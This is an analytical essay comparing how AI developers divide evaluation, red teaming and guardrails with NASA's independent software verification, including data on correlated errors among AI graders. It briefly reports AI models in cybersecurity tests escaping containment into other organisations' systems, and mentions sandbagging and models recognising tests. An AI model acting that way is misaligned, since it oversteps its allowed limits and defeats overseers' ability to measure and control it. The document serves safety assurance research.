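# Safety gaps from dividing AI evaluation, red teaming and guardrails across teams, and what NASA's independent software checks teach

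## How AI companies divide the work of checking a model

Companies that train large AI models check them for dangers before release, usually splitting the work among several groups. One group measures what a model can do, another attacks it, and a third builds the protections that surround it once customers start using it. Outside organisations sometimes run their own tests. Engineers call all of this work assurance, meaning whatever gives the people deciding on a release grounds to believe that the system is safe enough.

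Dividing the work makes sense because writing a virology exam and breaking a content filter take different skills, and people who did not build a filter are usually better at finding its weaknesses. But each group then works partly from what the others tell it, so a mistake can pass through several groups before anyone is in a position to notice it. Some work may also belong to no group.

### Evaluation, red teaming and guardrails

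Evaluation means measuring what a model can do or tends to do, usually on a fixed set of tasks. Evaluators can compare the resulting scores with those of earlier models.

Red teaming means attacking a model or its protections to find failures that fixed tests miss. It typically produces an example, such as a "jailbreak", which is a way of phrasing a request so that the model gives an answer it should have refused.

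Guardrails are the protections around a model in use. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, add classifiers (smaller models that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones), and monitor what users and the model do. The mix changes as a model moves from research to public release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company relies on sealed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when its own staff use the model, and protection against large-scale misuse after public release.

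The three jobs depend on one another. Guardrail builders need evaluation results to know what to guard against. Red teamers need those results too, since a jailbreak matters only if it produces a dangerous answer, and they need finished guardrails to attack. Evaluators use red-teaming methods to get past refusals, because a model that refuses to answer a question gets the same score as one that cannot answer it.

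Job titles are a poor guide to who does what, and a "red team" can do quite different work at two companies. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team stress-tests models to learn the full extent of their capabilities, which is mostly evaluation. OpenAI counts red teaming by human experts among the ways of confirming a capability estimate.

### One model's path to release

Suppose a company has trained a model that may be good at biology and wants to release it following the process in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

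Evaluators first estimate what a model can do. They run automated tests that are quick enough to repeat for every major release. A model might, for example, complete 70 of 100 laboratory troubleshooting tasks. The evaluators put the score in a Capabilities Report, explain how to interpret it, and send the report to a group of safety reviewers. The reviewers have to trust that the score reflects the model's best performance. This requires that the evaluators gave it good tools and enough attempts, and that it did not underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on ability, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after testing.

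The reviewers then compare the estimate with a risk threshold. The company decided beforehand that 60 tasks would be a warning sign, but the threshold is a description in words. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for example, if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The reviewers must judge whether an estimate of 70 tasks meets that description, and they may ask for a laboratory study or an outside opinion first. In this case they decide on High and tell the guardrail builders, who must trust that the threshold is set at the point where the danger starts.

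Verdicts can be less definite. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capability, its top level, in a forthcoming model called Astra. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Both verdicts called for stronger protection.

The builders then choose the guardrails. They list the ways the model could cause severe harm, pick a protection for each, and decide how well each protection has to work. For a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, they might train it to refuse such requests, put a classifier in front of it, and ban accounts that keep asking. They hand all this to the red teamers, who assume that the list is complete and that the version they attack is the one customers will get.

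The attack might take 300 hours and turn up two jailbreaks, which the builders patch. The red team passes on a record of how much effort each success took. Anyone who uses that record has to assume that the red team was about as skilled and persistent as a real attacker. Anthropic has tried to check this assumption. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes building an automated red-teaming system and comparing it with the bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks) that the company ran against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Anthropic wanted the system to match or beat what all the outsiders found together, and in October it recorded the goal as met. This comparison is a better test than the red team's own opinion of itself, though bounty hunters are still a stand-in for the well-funded state attackers that Anthropic also has in mind.

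OpenAI used to test its safeguards by repeating the capability test on the guarded model and checking whether the score dropped. It gave this up as flawed. A low score shows only that the model refuses plainly worded test questions, and attackers will use less direct wording. The company now assesses each safeguard separately. It also expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next with little new stress-testing. This saves a great deal of work, but the reader has to trust that attacks tried on an earlier model are enough to judge the safeguards on a stronger one.

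Somebody must then combine the pieces into a written risk report. OpenAI's version, the Safeguards Report, sets out the routes to harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work, the risk that remains and the limits of the information. These documents can become long chains of argument. The section on misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) runs to more than sixty pages and rests on eight numbered claims, including that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. One stated limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The people who write such reports rely on numbers that others produced, and readers have to trust them to have kept the caveats.

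In the last step, an executive reads the report and the reviewers' recommendation, then releases the model, delays it or restricts who can use it. The executive has the most authority of anyone in the process but is the furthest removed from the evidence. If the evaluators in the first step had used poor tools, and the model would have completed 95 tasks with better ones, the builders would have guarded only against novices when experts were also a risk. The red team would then have carefully tested the wrong guardrails, and the executive would have approved a report that was written honestly but reached a false conclusion.

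### Why capability tests run with the guardrails off

A guarded model's score depends on both its abilities and how often it refuses. A model that can't break into computers and one that is very capable of it but refuses to help will both score close to zero. Their risks are very different, because a jailbreak or theft of the model can remove the second model's refusals and leave its ability intact. OpenAI therefore tests a version that hardly ever refuses, using its most capable settings and the best available scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps).

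Companies remove safeguards to different degrees when they test models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the models in those tests ran without the classifiers and monitoring used with the company's public products but kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes tests a "helpful-only" model that lacks the safety training too. OpenAI also reduced safeguards in its own cybersecurity tests to allow full testing, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

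In ordinary use, guardrails also stop the model from doing damage itself, so an evaluator who removes them to get an accurate score removes that protection too. If the task is to break into a computer, the test environment then has to keep the model out of everyone else's computers. Anthropic says such testing "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". In 2026 containment failed at both companies, and their models got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did.

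Evaluators therefore depend on whoever builds and seals the test environment, sometimes an outside contractor. The six steps to release leave out this dependence, and the danger arises before anyone has written a Capabilities Report. The obvious remedy is to seal the environment more tightly, but Anthropic notes that internet access makes a test more realistic, so a sealed test may show less accurately what the model would do outside.

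*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI strengthened isolation and extended monitoring after its incident. The company more strongly isolated any work that runs code written by a model, and designed network controls so that one break-in does not by itself open a path to the internet. Earlier monitoring concentrated on internal use of its frontier models and on their largest training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. The new rules extend monitoring to all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, Astra's predecessor. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use.

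### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments, does the review in the middle of the sequence. It reads the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, judges the remaining risk and recommends what to do, but it cannot block a release. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes every final decision and may decide without the group.

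The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and can review decisions and demand information, and the board may reverse a decision. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments, gave the committee itself authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. By 2026, when OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law, the committee belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent.

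So people at the top can stop a release, but the committee is one step further from the tests than the executive is. It is harder to establish who does the work at the bottom, because OpenAI disputes a report that it disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In August, OpenAI announced that it would extend the framework to cover all of training, after pausing part of its training for two weeks and putting its largest planned run on hold.

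Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, the company's specialists draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the report is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the management that helps choose the board. The report needs approval from both bodies only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that competitors already create.

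The Responsible Scaling Officer has an unusually broad role: approving releases, overseeing and interpreting the policy, and receiving reports of violations. But staff can also report violations to an executive outside the officer's reporting line, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member.

Anthropic's timing also differs from the imaginary company's. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and a new model may come out between reports. Each release has its own system card, which describes the model and its test results. A public model significantly more capable than its predecessors also requires a separate analysis.

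Reaching a threshold at Anthropic also triggers less automatically than it once did. The first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations alone. Its leaders can still choose to stop, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

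Google DeepMind's thresholds are the "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework. Under the versions published in 2025, a model that reaches a critical capability level goes on general release only after a corporate governance body accepts its safety case, a structured argument that the protections are good enough. The company's 2025 technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models also describes "assurance evaluations", which staff outside the development team run without showing the developers the questions. This is meant to stop anyone from training a model to pass the tests, but the evaluators and developers still both work for Google.

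### Why NASA, and where the comparison breaks down

For decades, NASA has split safety work among engineers, managers, contractors and separate checkers while under pressure to keep to a schedule. It also pays people other than the developers to check its software, a practice called independent verification and validation (IV&V). Independence can refer to who does the checking, who directs it or who pays for it. Outsiders investigated two NASA disasters publicly and in great detail, whereas AI companies have so far produced much of the evidence about their own failures.

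The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in cold weather. A presidential commission led by William Rogers found that the officials who decided to launch did not know about the engineers' recent objections.

Columbia, also carrying seven people, broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003 because insulating foam had knocked a hole in its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, led by retired admiral Harold Gehman, blamed NASA's organisation and culture as much as the foam.

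Neither accident began in software, but the way people and organisations handled what they knew might carry over to AI. Three suspected failures are worth testing for. A handoff gap is a duty, assumption or warning that falls between two teams' remits, so neither deals with it. Responsibility is diffused when several people share a duty and each leaves it to the others. Capture happens when checkers come to serve the interests of those they check, through money, careers or close relationships.

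AI companies can learn only so much from NASA, partly because they work faster. The shuttle flew for thirty years, and its programmers changed its flight software slowly and under formal control. OpenAI says it relies on automated tests partly because its releases are becoming more frequent, and Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026. An independent check that takes half a year may suit a spacecraft, but an AI company could replace its model before the check is finished.

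Someone checking shuttle software could compare the program with written requirements, but there is no agreed specification of a safe AI model. Even OpenAI's own documents define severe harm differently. Its 2025 framework defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while its framework for regulators sets the line at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can easily become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity. An outside checker therefore has to judge the company's standard as well as the model, and can expect disagreement about both.

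## What independence means: who does the checking, who directs it and who pays

A checker can be independent in one way but not another. For example, a contractor may have had no part in building a system but still take orders from the manager in charge of building it. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes the distinctions engineers use for such cases. The council advises the US government on science and engineering, and its committee had studied how NASA checked the shuttle's software.

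### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Technical independence means that the checkers must not have helped to develop the system and must reach their own understanding of the problem without the developers' influence. The committee thought this fresh viewpoint critical for catching subtle mistakes that the developers' tests miss. The checkers should also have their own test and analysis tools. Few projects can afford a second compiler or flight simulator, so the committee accepted that teams often share them. In that case the checkers should test the shared tools first, because a fault in a tool can hide a fault in the software.

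Managerial independence means that the checkers work outside both the contractor that writes the software and the program that needs it. They decide which parts to examine, how and in what order, and which problems to pursue. The committee also wanted them to report their findings to the developers and the system's managers at the same time, which prevents the developers from softening the findings before the managers see them.

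Financial independence means that someone outside the contractor and the program controls the checkers' budget. Otherwise a program that is short of money can spend the checkers' funds on something else, or threaten to. (Funding can also bend judgement without any threat.)

The committee concluded that the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston was managerially independent of the shuttle program but financially dependent on it. The office reported to the center's director, and the shuttle program provided part of its money for checking software.

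### Four ways to arrange the checking

The committee described four arrangements in use at the time. "Prime integrator" is its term for the organisation that manages a whole project, hardware and software together.

| Form | Whom the checkers answer to | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A part of the customer's organisation with no direct role in the development | One Navy laboratory writes software for the Trident submarine and another checks it | Distance from the developers can slow the findings |
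| Modified | The same prime integrator that directs the developers | Two contractors, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, on the shuttle | Direction and money come from the developers' own boss |
| Internal | A different level of management in the developers' company | IBM's checking team on the shuttle | Profit, peer pressure and a shared culture affect both teams |
| Embedded | The developers' own managers | A checker who attends the developers' code reviews and uses their checklists | Checkers may approve the group's mistakes without noticing |

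Classical checking is meant for software whose failure could kill people or lose a mission. It has all three kinds of independence, but the checkers and developers usually still work closely together so that corrections arrive in time.

The shuttle had the modified and internal forms at once. Intermetrics was a separate company, and its contract gave it some protection, but it reported to NASA at the same level as the developers. It concentrated on the software for ascent and descent, and examined other parts only after the program identified them as pressing. A team with full managerial independence would have chosen for itself what to examine. The committee noted that the Air Force and Navy sometimes had their checking contractor report to a group completely outside the program. NASA could have done the same through the safety office at its headquarters.

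The weaker forms of independence have advantages too. An internal team already knows the system, so it costs less and needs less time to learn. An embedded team can tell a developer about a mistake the same day. But any independence an embedded team has comes from its members' diligence and integrity, since nothing in the organisation protects them if they disagree with everyone else.

### How NASA's current wording differs

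NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) keeps the three kinds of independence but defines them differently. Technical independence requires checkers who "are not involved in the development of the system or its elements" and who have their own understanding of the problem. The standard no longer requires separate tools, but NASA does require checkers to verify the test environment, including simulations, and a note allows them to check the developers' analysis tools. This gives them good grounds to inspect a tool they share with the developers.

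The wording on funding is also looser. In 1993, the budget had to be outside the control of both the contractor and the program. NASA now asks that a group "independent of the software development organization" control it, which, read literally, could be the program office. But it now also requires that funding be available for the checkers to complete their work.

On management, NASA is stricter in one respect, since the checkers must be able to send findings to the program's managers without the developers' approval. The checkers choose what to test, but they must negotiate their plan with the project, and NASA's safety authority must agree to the negotiated plan.

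NASA takes its definitions of verification ("you built it right") and validation ("you built the right thing") from the engineering standard IEEE 1012. Its definition of the independent version comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, which requires the checking organisation to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. Only the classical form clearly meets that definition. The 1993 committee used the same term for checks by any organisation that was "in some way independent". NASA headquarters had told the committee in 1992 that the checker need only be neither the developer nor the acquirer of the software. Intermetrics met that requirement while the shuttle program directed and paid it. A claim of "independent" checking therefore means little unless one knows which definition the speaker is using.

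### When a second check adds little

The case for technical independence is partly arithmetic. Suppose two checkers each miss a fault with probability *p*. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability *p* times *p*. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the two always miss the same faults. Then

P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

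The *p*² is coincidence. The rest is the covariance, the extra probability that comes from a tendency to miss the same things. For a miss rate of 10%:

| Correlation | Chance that both miss | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 1, the second check costs as much as the first and finds nothing new.

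A weaker second checker can be the better choice if its mistakes are unrelated to the first checker's. If the first checker misses 10% of faults and the second misses 20%, but their misses are unrelated, 2% of faults get past both. With two checkers that each miss 10% and whose misses correlate at 0.3, 3.7% get past both.

Correlation between checkers' misses also increases the chance of a double miss by a larger factor when the checkers are good. If two checkers each miss 1% of faults, a correlation of 0.3 raises the chance that both miss the same fault from 0.01% to about 0.31%, which is about 31 times as high. If each misses 10%, the same correlation makes a double miss 3.7 times as likely.

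Some faults are harder to see than others, so two checkers' misses can be correlated even if the checkers have never met. Giving them separate managers and budgets doesn't change this. If half of all faults are easy and nobody misses them, and each checker independently misses 20% of the hard ones, then each misses 10% of faults overall. Both miss 4% of the hard faults, which is 2% of all faults and double the 1% expected if their misses were uncorrelated.

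### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known test of this point is an experiment with programmers. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and all the versions run together and take a majority vote. The usual calculation of its benefits assumed that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported an experiment, partly funded by NASA, that tested this assumption.

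Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program.

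Six of the programs never failed, and the worst got more than 99% of the inputs right. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 125 such inputs. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence.

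In one pair of programs, the Virginia program failed 2,297 times and the Irvine program 936 times. By chance alone, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. Although the correlation between their failures was only about 0.22, when failures are rare, as with the good checkers above, even a modest correlation produces far more shared failures than chance would.

Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary gaps in reasoning. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either zero or 180 degrees, for example, and more than one student forgot the second case. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggested that parts of the problem may have been harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes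 and leaves the common ones. They did not think the specification was to blame.

Supporters of N-version programming objected, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They said that the students in the experiment had worked casually, that the testing was inadequate and the problem small, and that their own, more disciplined experiment had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the work. Their programs had failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, far less often than programs in the critics' earlier experiments that reported a failure rate. The critics' later experiment had counted identical faults but, as far as Knight and Leveson could find, had never tested whether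 the programs failed independently. Even different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a vote among the programs can then give the wrong result.

The complaint about size is stronger. Knight and Leveson had themselves said that their result covered only one problem and small programs, and that it did not show N-version programming to be useless. But a NASA-led group that included Kelly then collected the same kind of data from 20 programs written at four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the group's paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, reached the same conclusion as theirs.

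American regulators in effect allow a critical airliner system no more than one failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argue that no experiment, even one with favourable results, can justify assuming independent failures in systems that must be that reliable.

The result probably also applies to checking programs, although that is a different job from writing them. Knight and Leveson reasoned that people who write tests are likely to make the same common errors as people who write programs. They cited an experiment by Leveson and Timothy Shimeall in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

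### The same experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents that write software. It used the original specification and varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200-test screen, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many agents made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

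Voting still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the maximum fell from 10,469 to 419. But 419 is also the number of joint failures they counted within each programming language, so voting seems to have removed the erratic failures and left the shared ones.

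*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested voting among programs that twelve models wrote for 224 programming problems. Voting in groups of three or five programs achieved a little over 40% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written the whole group.

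### What AI safety teams share

AI safety teams can share more than a specification. They often need a test harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and records what it does. If a shared harness cuts off long outputs, the evaluators will record a failed task and the red team a failed attack, though both may have succeeded. The two results will then seem to confirm each other.

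A shared grading model causes similar trouble. People cannot read every answer from a large test, so teams use a language model to grade them. Suppose the grader labels a dangerous answer harmless because it is written as fiction. The evaluators will underestimate how dangerous the tested model is, and the red team will discard a working jailbreak. If the guardrail builders trained their classifier on the same grader's labels, it will tend to let similar answers through.

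If the builders and the red team share a threat list, the correlation between their misses can reach 1. When the list leaves out a route to harm, the builders do not protect against it, the red team does not attack it, and nobody's score gets worse. A second red team working from the same list would not test that route either.

### How often AI graders err together

Using a different grader for each team is an obvious remedy, but models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes:

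effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and at that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

More capable judges may make more similar errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula for two checkers gives a similar ratio, about 7.4, for an error rate of 8%.

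Evidence is mixed on whether changing supplier makes errors less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between suppliers, with an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's. Mixing strong models with weaker, openly available ones did help, because the two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five weaker judges to six strong ones doubled the effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a more varied panel can be less accurate. The majority vote of the three best judges alone was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for the mixed panel.

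Some of this correlation may come from errors in the answer key. Good judges will all be marked wrong on a mislabeled item, which matters most for judges who make few real errors. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the labels at random and the correlation barely moved, but they report that check for the weaker judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, but could not separate shared training from other causes, such as disagreement among the human raters. These experiments tested graders of ordinary text, and monitors watching for rare, deliberate misconduct might be more or less correlated with each other.

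### Hard cases

Suppose an outside institute with its own staff and budget tests a company's model using the company's harness and grader. Under NASA's current wording, the institute could qualify as independent on all three counts. Under the 1993 wording, it would first have to test those tools. The older rule is better here because the institute is independent of the company for some faults but not others. It may think of dangerous questions that the company never considered, so the questions it misses have little to do with the ones the company misses. But both will miss any fault that the grader fails to detect. The institute could measure how much this matters by having its own experts mark a set of answers, including dangerous ones, then running the grader on the same answers and counting its mistakes.

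If the institute has its own tools but the company chooses the topics, the institute has technical independence. It may do excellent work on biology, but its fresh viewpoint can't help with cybersecurity if the company never asks about it. Intermetrics was in a similar position when the shuttle program decided which other parts of the software Intermetrics should examine.

It is harder to say whether checkers are still independent if they read the developers' documents. The 1993 committee wanted checkers to form their understanding without the developers' influence, while NASA expects them to work with the developers to understand the evidence and then develop their own view. A red team that knows how the guardrails work will find weaknesses faster, but it may adopt the builders' idea of what needs guarding. It can keep most of the speed and most of its independence by writing its own list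 of threats before it reads the builders' list.

Two organisations might have separate staff, managers, money and software, and use leading models from different suppliers as graders. They would meet every definition in this section, since those definitions concern people, organisations and budgets. But the two graders' errors could still correlate at 0.4 or more, based on Hossain and colleagues' figures. Human experts could mark a sample of the answers from both organisations to find out how many dangerous ones both graders had passed.

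## NASA's independent software checking: origins, near-abolition and record

NASA began paying an outside company to check the shuttle's software because of the Challenger accident, although software played no part in it. The Rogers Commission described a "silent safety program" at NASA that had lost some of its effectiveness after the Apollo flights. It recommended a safety office that reported directly to the head of NASA and was independent of the programs it oversaw, and NASA created one in 1986. The commission also wanted the National Research Council to audit how NASA assessed the shuttle's risks, and the auditors examined the software as well.

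### Feynman's praise and the council's doubts

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, had already examined the software checking and rated it as of the highest quality. In a personal appendix to the commission's report, he described a separate group of checkers who took an "adversary attitude" to the programmers and tested each program as a customer would. They had found unexpected errors only about six times. Feynman saw none of the gradual self-deception he had found in the work on the boosters and main engines. But some managers thought such expensive tests were unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history. Feynman wanted NASA to resist these managers, because even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another. The National Research Council's *Independent Verification and Validation for Space Shuttle Flight Software* (1992) repeats this warning.

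One group at IBM wrote the shuttle's main programs, and another verified them. The two groups shared a boss higher up and worked for the shuttle program under one contract, according to the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress (GAO, 1991). In January 1988, the council's auditors called the process well run but questioned its independence. They wanted NASA to make people outside both the shuttle program and the NASA centers that developed the shuttle responsible for approving the checks. In March, the House science committee urged NASA to set up independent checking.

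Feynman and the auditors could both be right. He was judging how well the checkers worked in 1986, while the auditors were concerned with the structure around them, which would matter most if a manager later wanted less checking.

NASA still thought its procedures adequate, but in May 1988 it agreed to expand a contract with Intermetrics, at about $4 million a year, so the company could check the software independently. It also promised a steering group to recommend improvements. The group's 16 members met once, for two days in June. They agreed the program needed a written policy on checking and could benefit from more independence. Then the chairman moved to the space station program, and the group never sent NASA formal recommendations. By December 1990, the policy was still not in force.

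### Six recommendations out of 219

By the time GAO reported in February 1991, Intermetrics had made 219 recommendations and NASA had acted on six. NASA had ruled that 133 were invalid or needed no software change, deferred 29 minor ones, and not yet decided on the other 51. Shuttle officials concluded from this that the contract added little. They told GAO that the problems Intermetrics found were either insignificant or would have been caught by NASA's own checks, and they planned to end the work that year. GAO replied that NASA would then be back where it was in 1988, and recommended independent checking outside the shuttle program's control.

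The six changes are weaker evidence against Intermetrics than they seem. Zelkowitz and Rus explain in *The Role of Independent Verification and Validation in Maintaining a Safety Critical Evolutionary Software* (2001) that every edit to flight software risks adding a new fault. NASA therefore left minor faults alone until it had another reason to edit that part of the program.

The 133 rejections are harder to explain. Intermetrics could have appealed to NASA headquarters but accepted every decision. Perhaps most of its suggestions weren't worth acting on, or perhaps it didn't want to fight the office that paid it; the figures are consistent with both.

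### The plan to end the contract in 1992

NASA asked the National Research Council for another review. Nancy Leveson, who had run the N-version experiment with Knight, chaired the committee. Meanwhile, the shuttle program planned to end the contract by October 1992. Intermetrics and its subcontractor had 24 people on the work, down from 40, and it cost $3.2 million a year. NASA was spending about $100 million a year on developing and checking the shuttle's flight software.

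The program believed, with some reason, that the software and the developers' own checks were mature enough to do without a second company. IBM had 153 people working on the shuttle's software, with an average of 13 years' experience of it, while the Intermetrics staff averaged 6.7 years with shuttle systems. By IBM's own measures, its checkers found about 98% of errors before IBM first released a new version. The National Research Council recorded in its final report of 1993 that no error in the primary software had ever threatened a crew in flight. Officials now agreed that Intermetrics had been valuable and said they would keep the contract if money were no issue, but they thought they could spend the money better elsewhere.

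The committee rejected the plan in July 1992. Its best evidence was 37 official error reports that Intermetrics and its subcontractor had written or prompted. Twelve described "severity 1" errors, which could destroy the shuttle or kill its crew. The developers' checks had missed several of these. Four concerned the way IBM's primary software worked with the backup software, which Rockwell wrote. One could have shut down all the main engines, and the other three could have destroyed the shuttle if its crew had needed the backup software while aborting an ascent.

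It is not surprising that Intermetrics, an outsider, found those four. It had instructions to examine how IBM's and Rockwell's software interacted, while each of those companies had good reason to concentrate on its own.

The committee also disputed the idea that old software is safe. The shuttle's two latest updates had each changed about 5% of the code, and many of the original programmers had left for newer projects. When NASA moved the shuttle's computers to a longer format for memory addresses, programmers used some bits reserved for the processor, which could have made the computers jump to unknown places in memory. Intermetrics wrote five reports about this. NASA classed them as severity 4 or 5, the lowest grades, because the repair affected only documents and the compiler, which turns source code into computer instructions.

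The committee also worried that the developers valued consensus so much that someone with doubts might keep quiet, although it had found no case of this. It was unimpressed by an offer from the safety office at Johnson Space Center to take over part of the work, because the office would have checked whether the contractors followed their procedures without examining the software itself.

The review had two weaknesses. First, NASA had asked the committee not to judge Intermetrics' performance, which the committee admitted was difficult because the case for continuing depended partly on the company's ability. Second, Intermetrics supplied the compiler for the shuttle's software, though GAO had described it as a contractor "not involved in shuttle software". Some of the faults Intermetrics reported were in the compiler's own library, where its technical independence was doubtful.

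IBM, Rockwell and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center all objected to the committee's conclusion that the process was inadequate without independent checking. Each said the evidence did not support this for its own part of the work. The National Research Council answered that it had been judging the whole process. According to the council, NASA kept the contract and made independent checking a permanent part of the shuttle program. But NASA left the program in charge of the checkers, which the 1988 auditors, GAO and Leveson's committee had all advised against.

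### What the developers' checks left out

The committee's final report found gaps in three places that more inspection of the same kind would not have closed.

Developers compared their code with the written requirements but seldom asked whether the requirements were right. In May 1992, on the first flight of the shuttle Endeavour, a routine for calculating a rendezvous with an Intelsat satellite failed to reach an answer. IBM had coded the routine as specified, but the routine compared very precise numbers with limits stored at a lower precision. The crew nearly had to give up the rescue before controllers sent up a suitable value.

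The committee thought that Intermetrics might well have found this fault if it had been allowed to continue its work. After an earlier problem with precision, Intermetrics had built a tool that found more than 3,400 places where the primary software assigned numbers of one precision to variables of another. To save money, NASA then limited detailed analysis to functions it considered critical to safety, which excluded the rendezvous routine. This is the clearest example of how the checkers' work suffered because the shuttle program controlled their budget and chose what they examined.

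Interactions between subsystems were a second weak spot. Each contractor's inspectors relied on written descriptions of other contractors' software and did not check beyond them. The committee could not find anyone who did a coordinated analysis of the whole system, either before programmers wrote the code or after NASA combined the parts.

Inspectors also paid little attention to "off-nominal" cases, such as a crew error or several failures at once. The shuttle had flown with nine severity 1 errors that only unusual combinations of events would trigger. Herbert Hecht studied two software versions for NASA and estimated that better handling of rare conditions could prevent more than two-thirds of the most severe failures. Intermetrics did examine such cases, and found seven severity 1 errors in the software for aborting a flight. NASA issued waivers for six of them, which formally allowed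 the shuttle to fly with the known faults.

### The program at Fairmont

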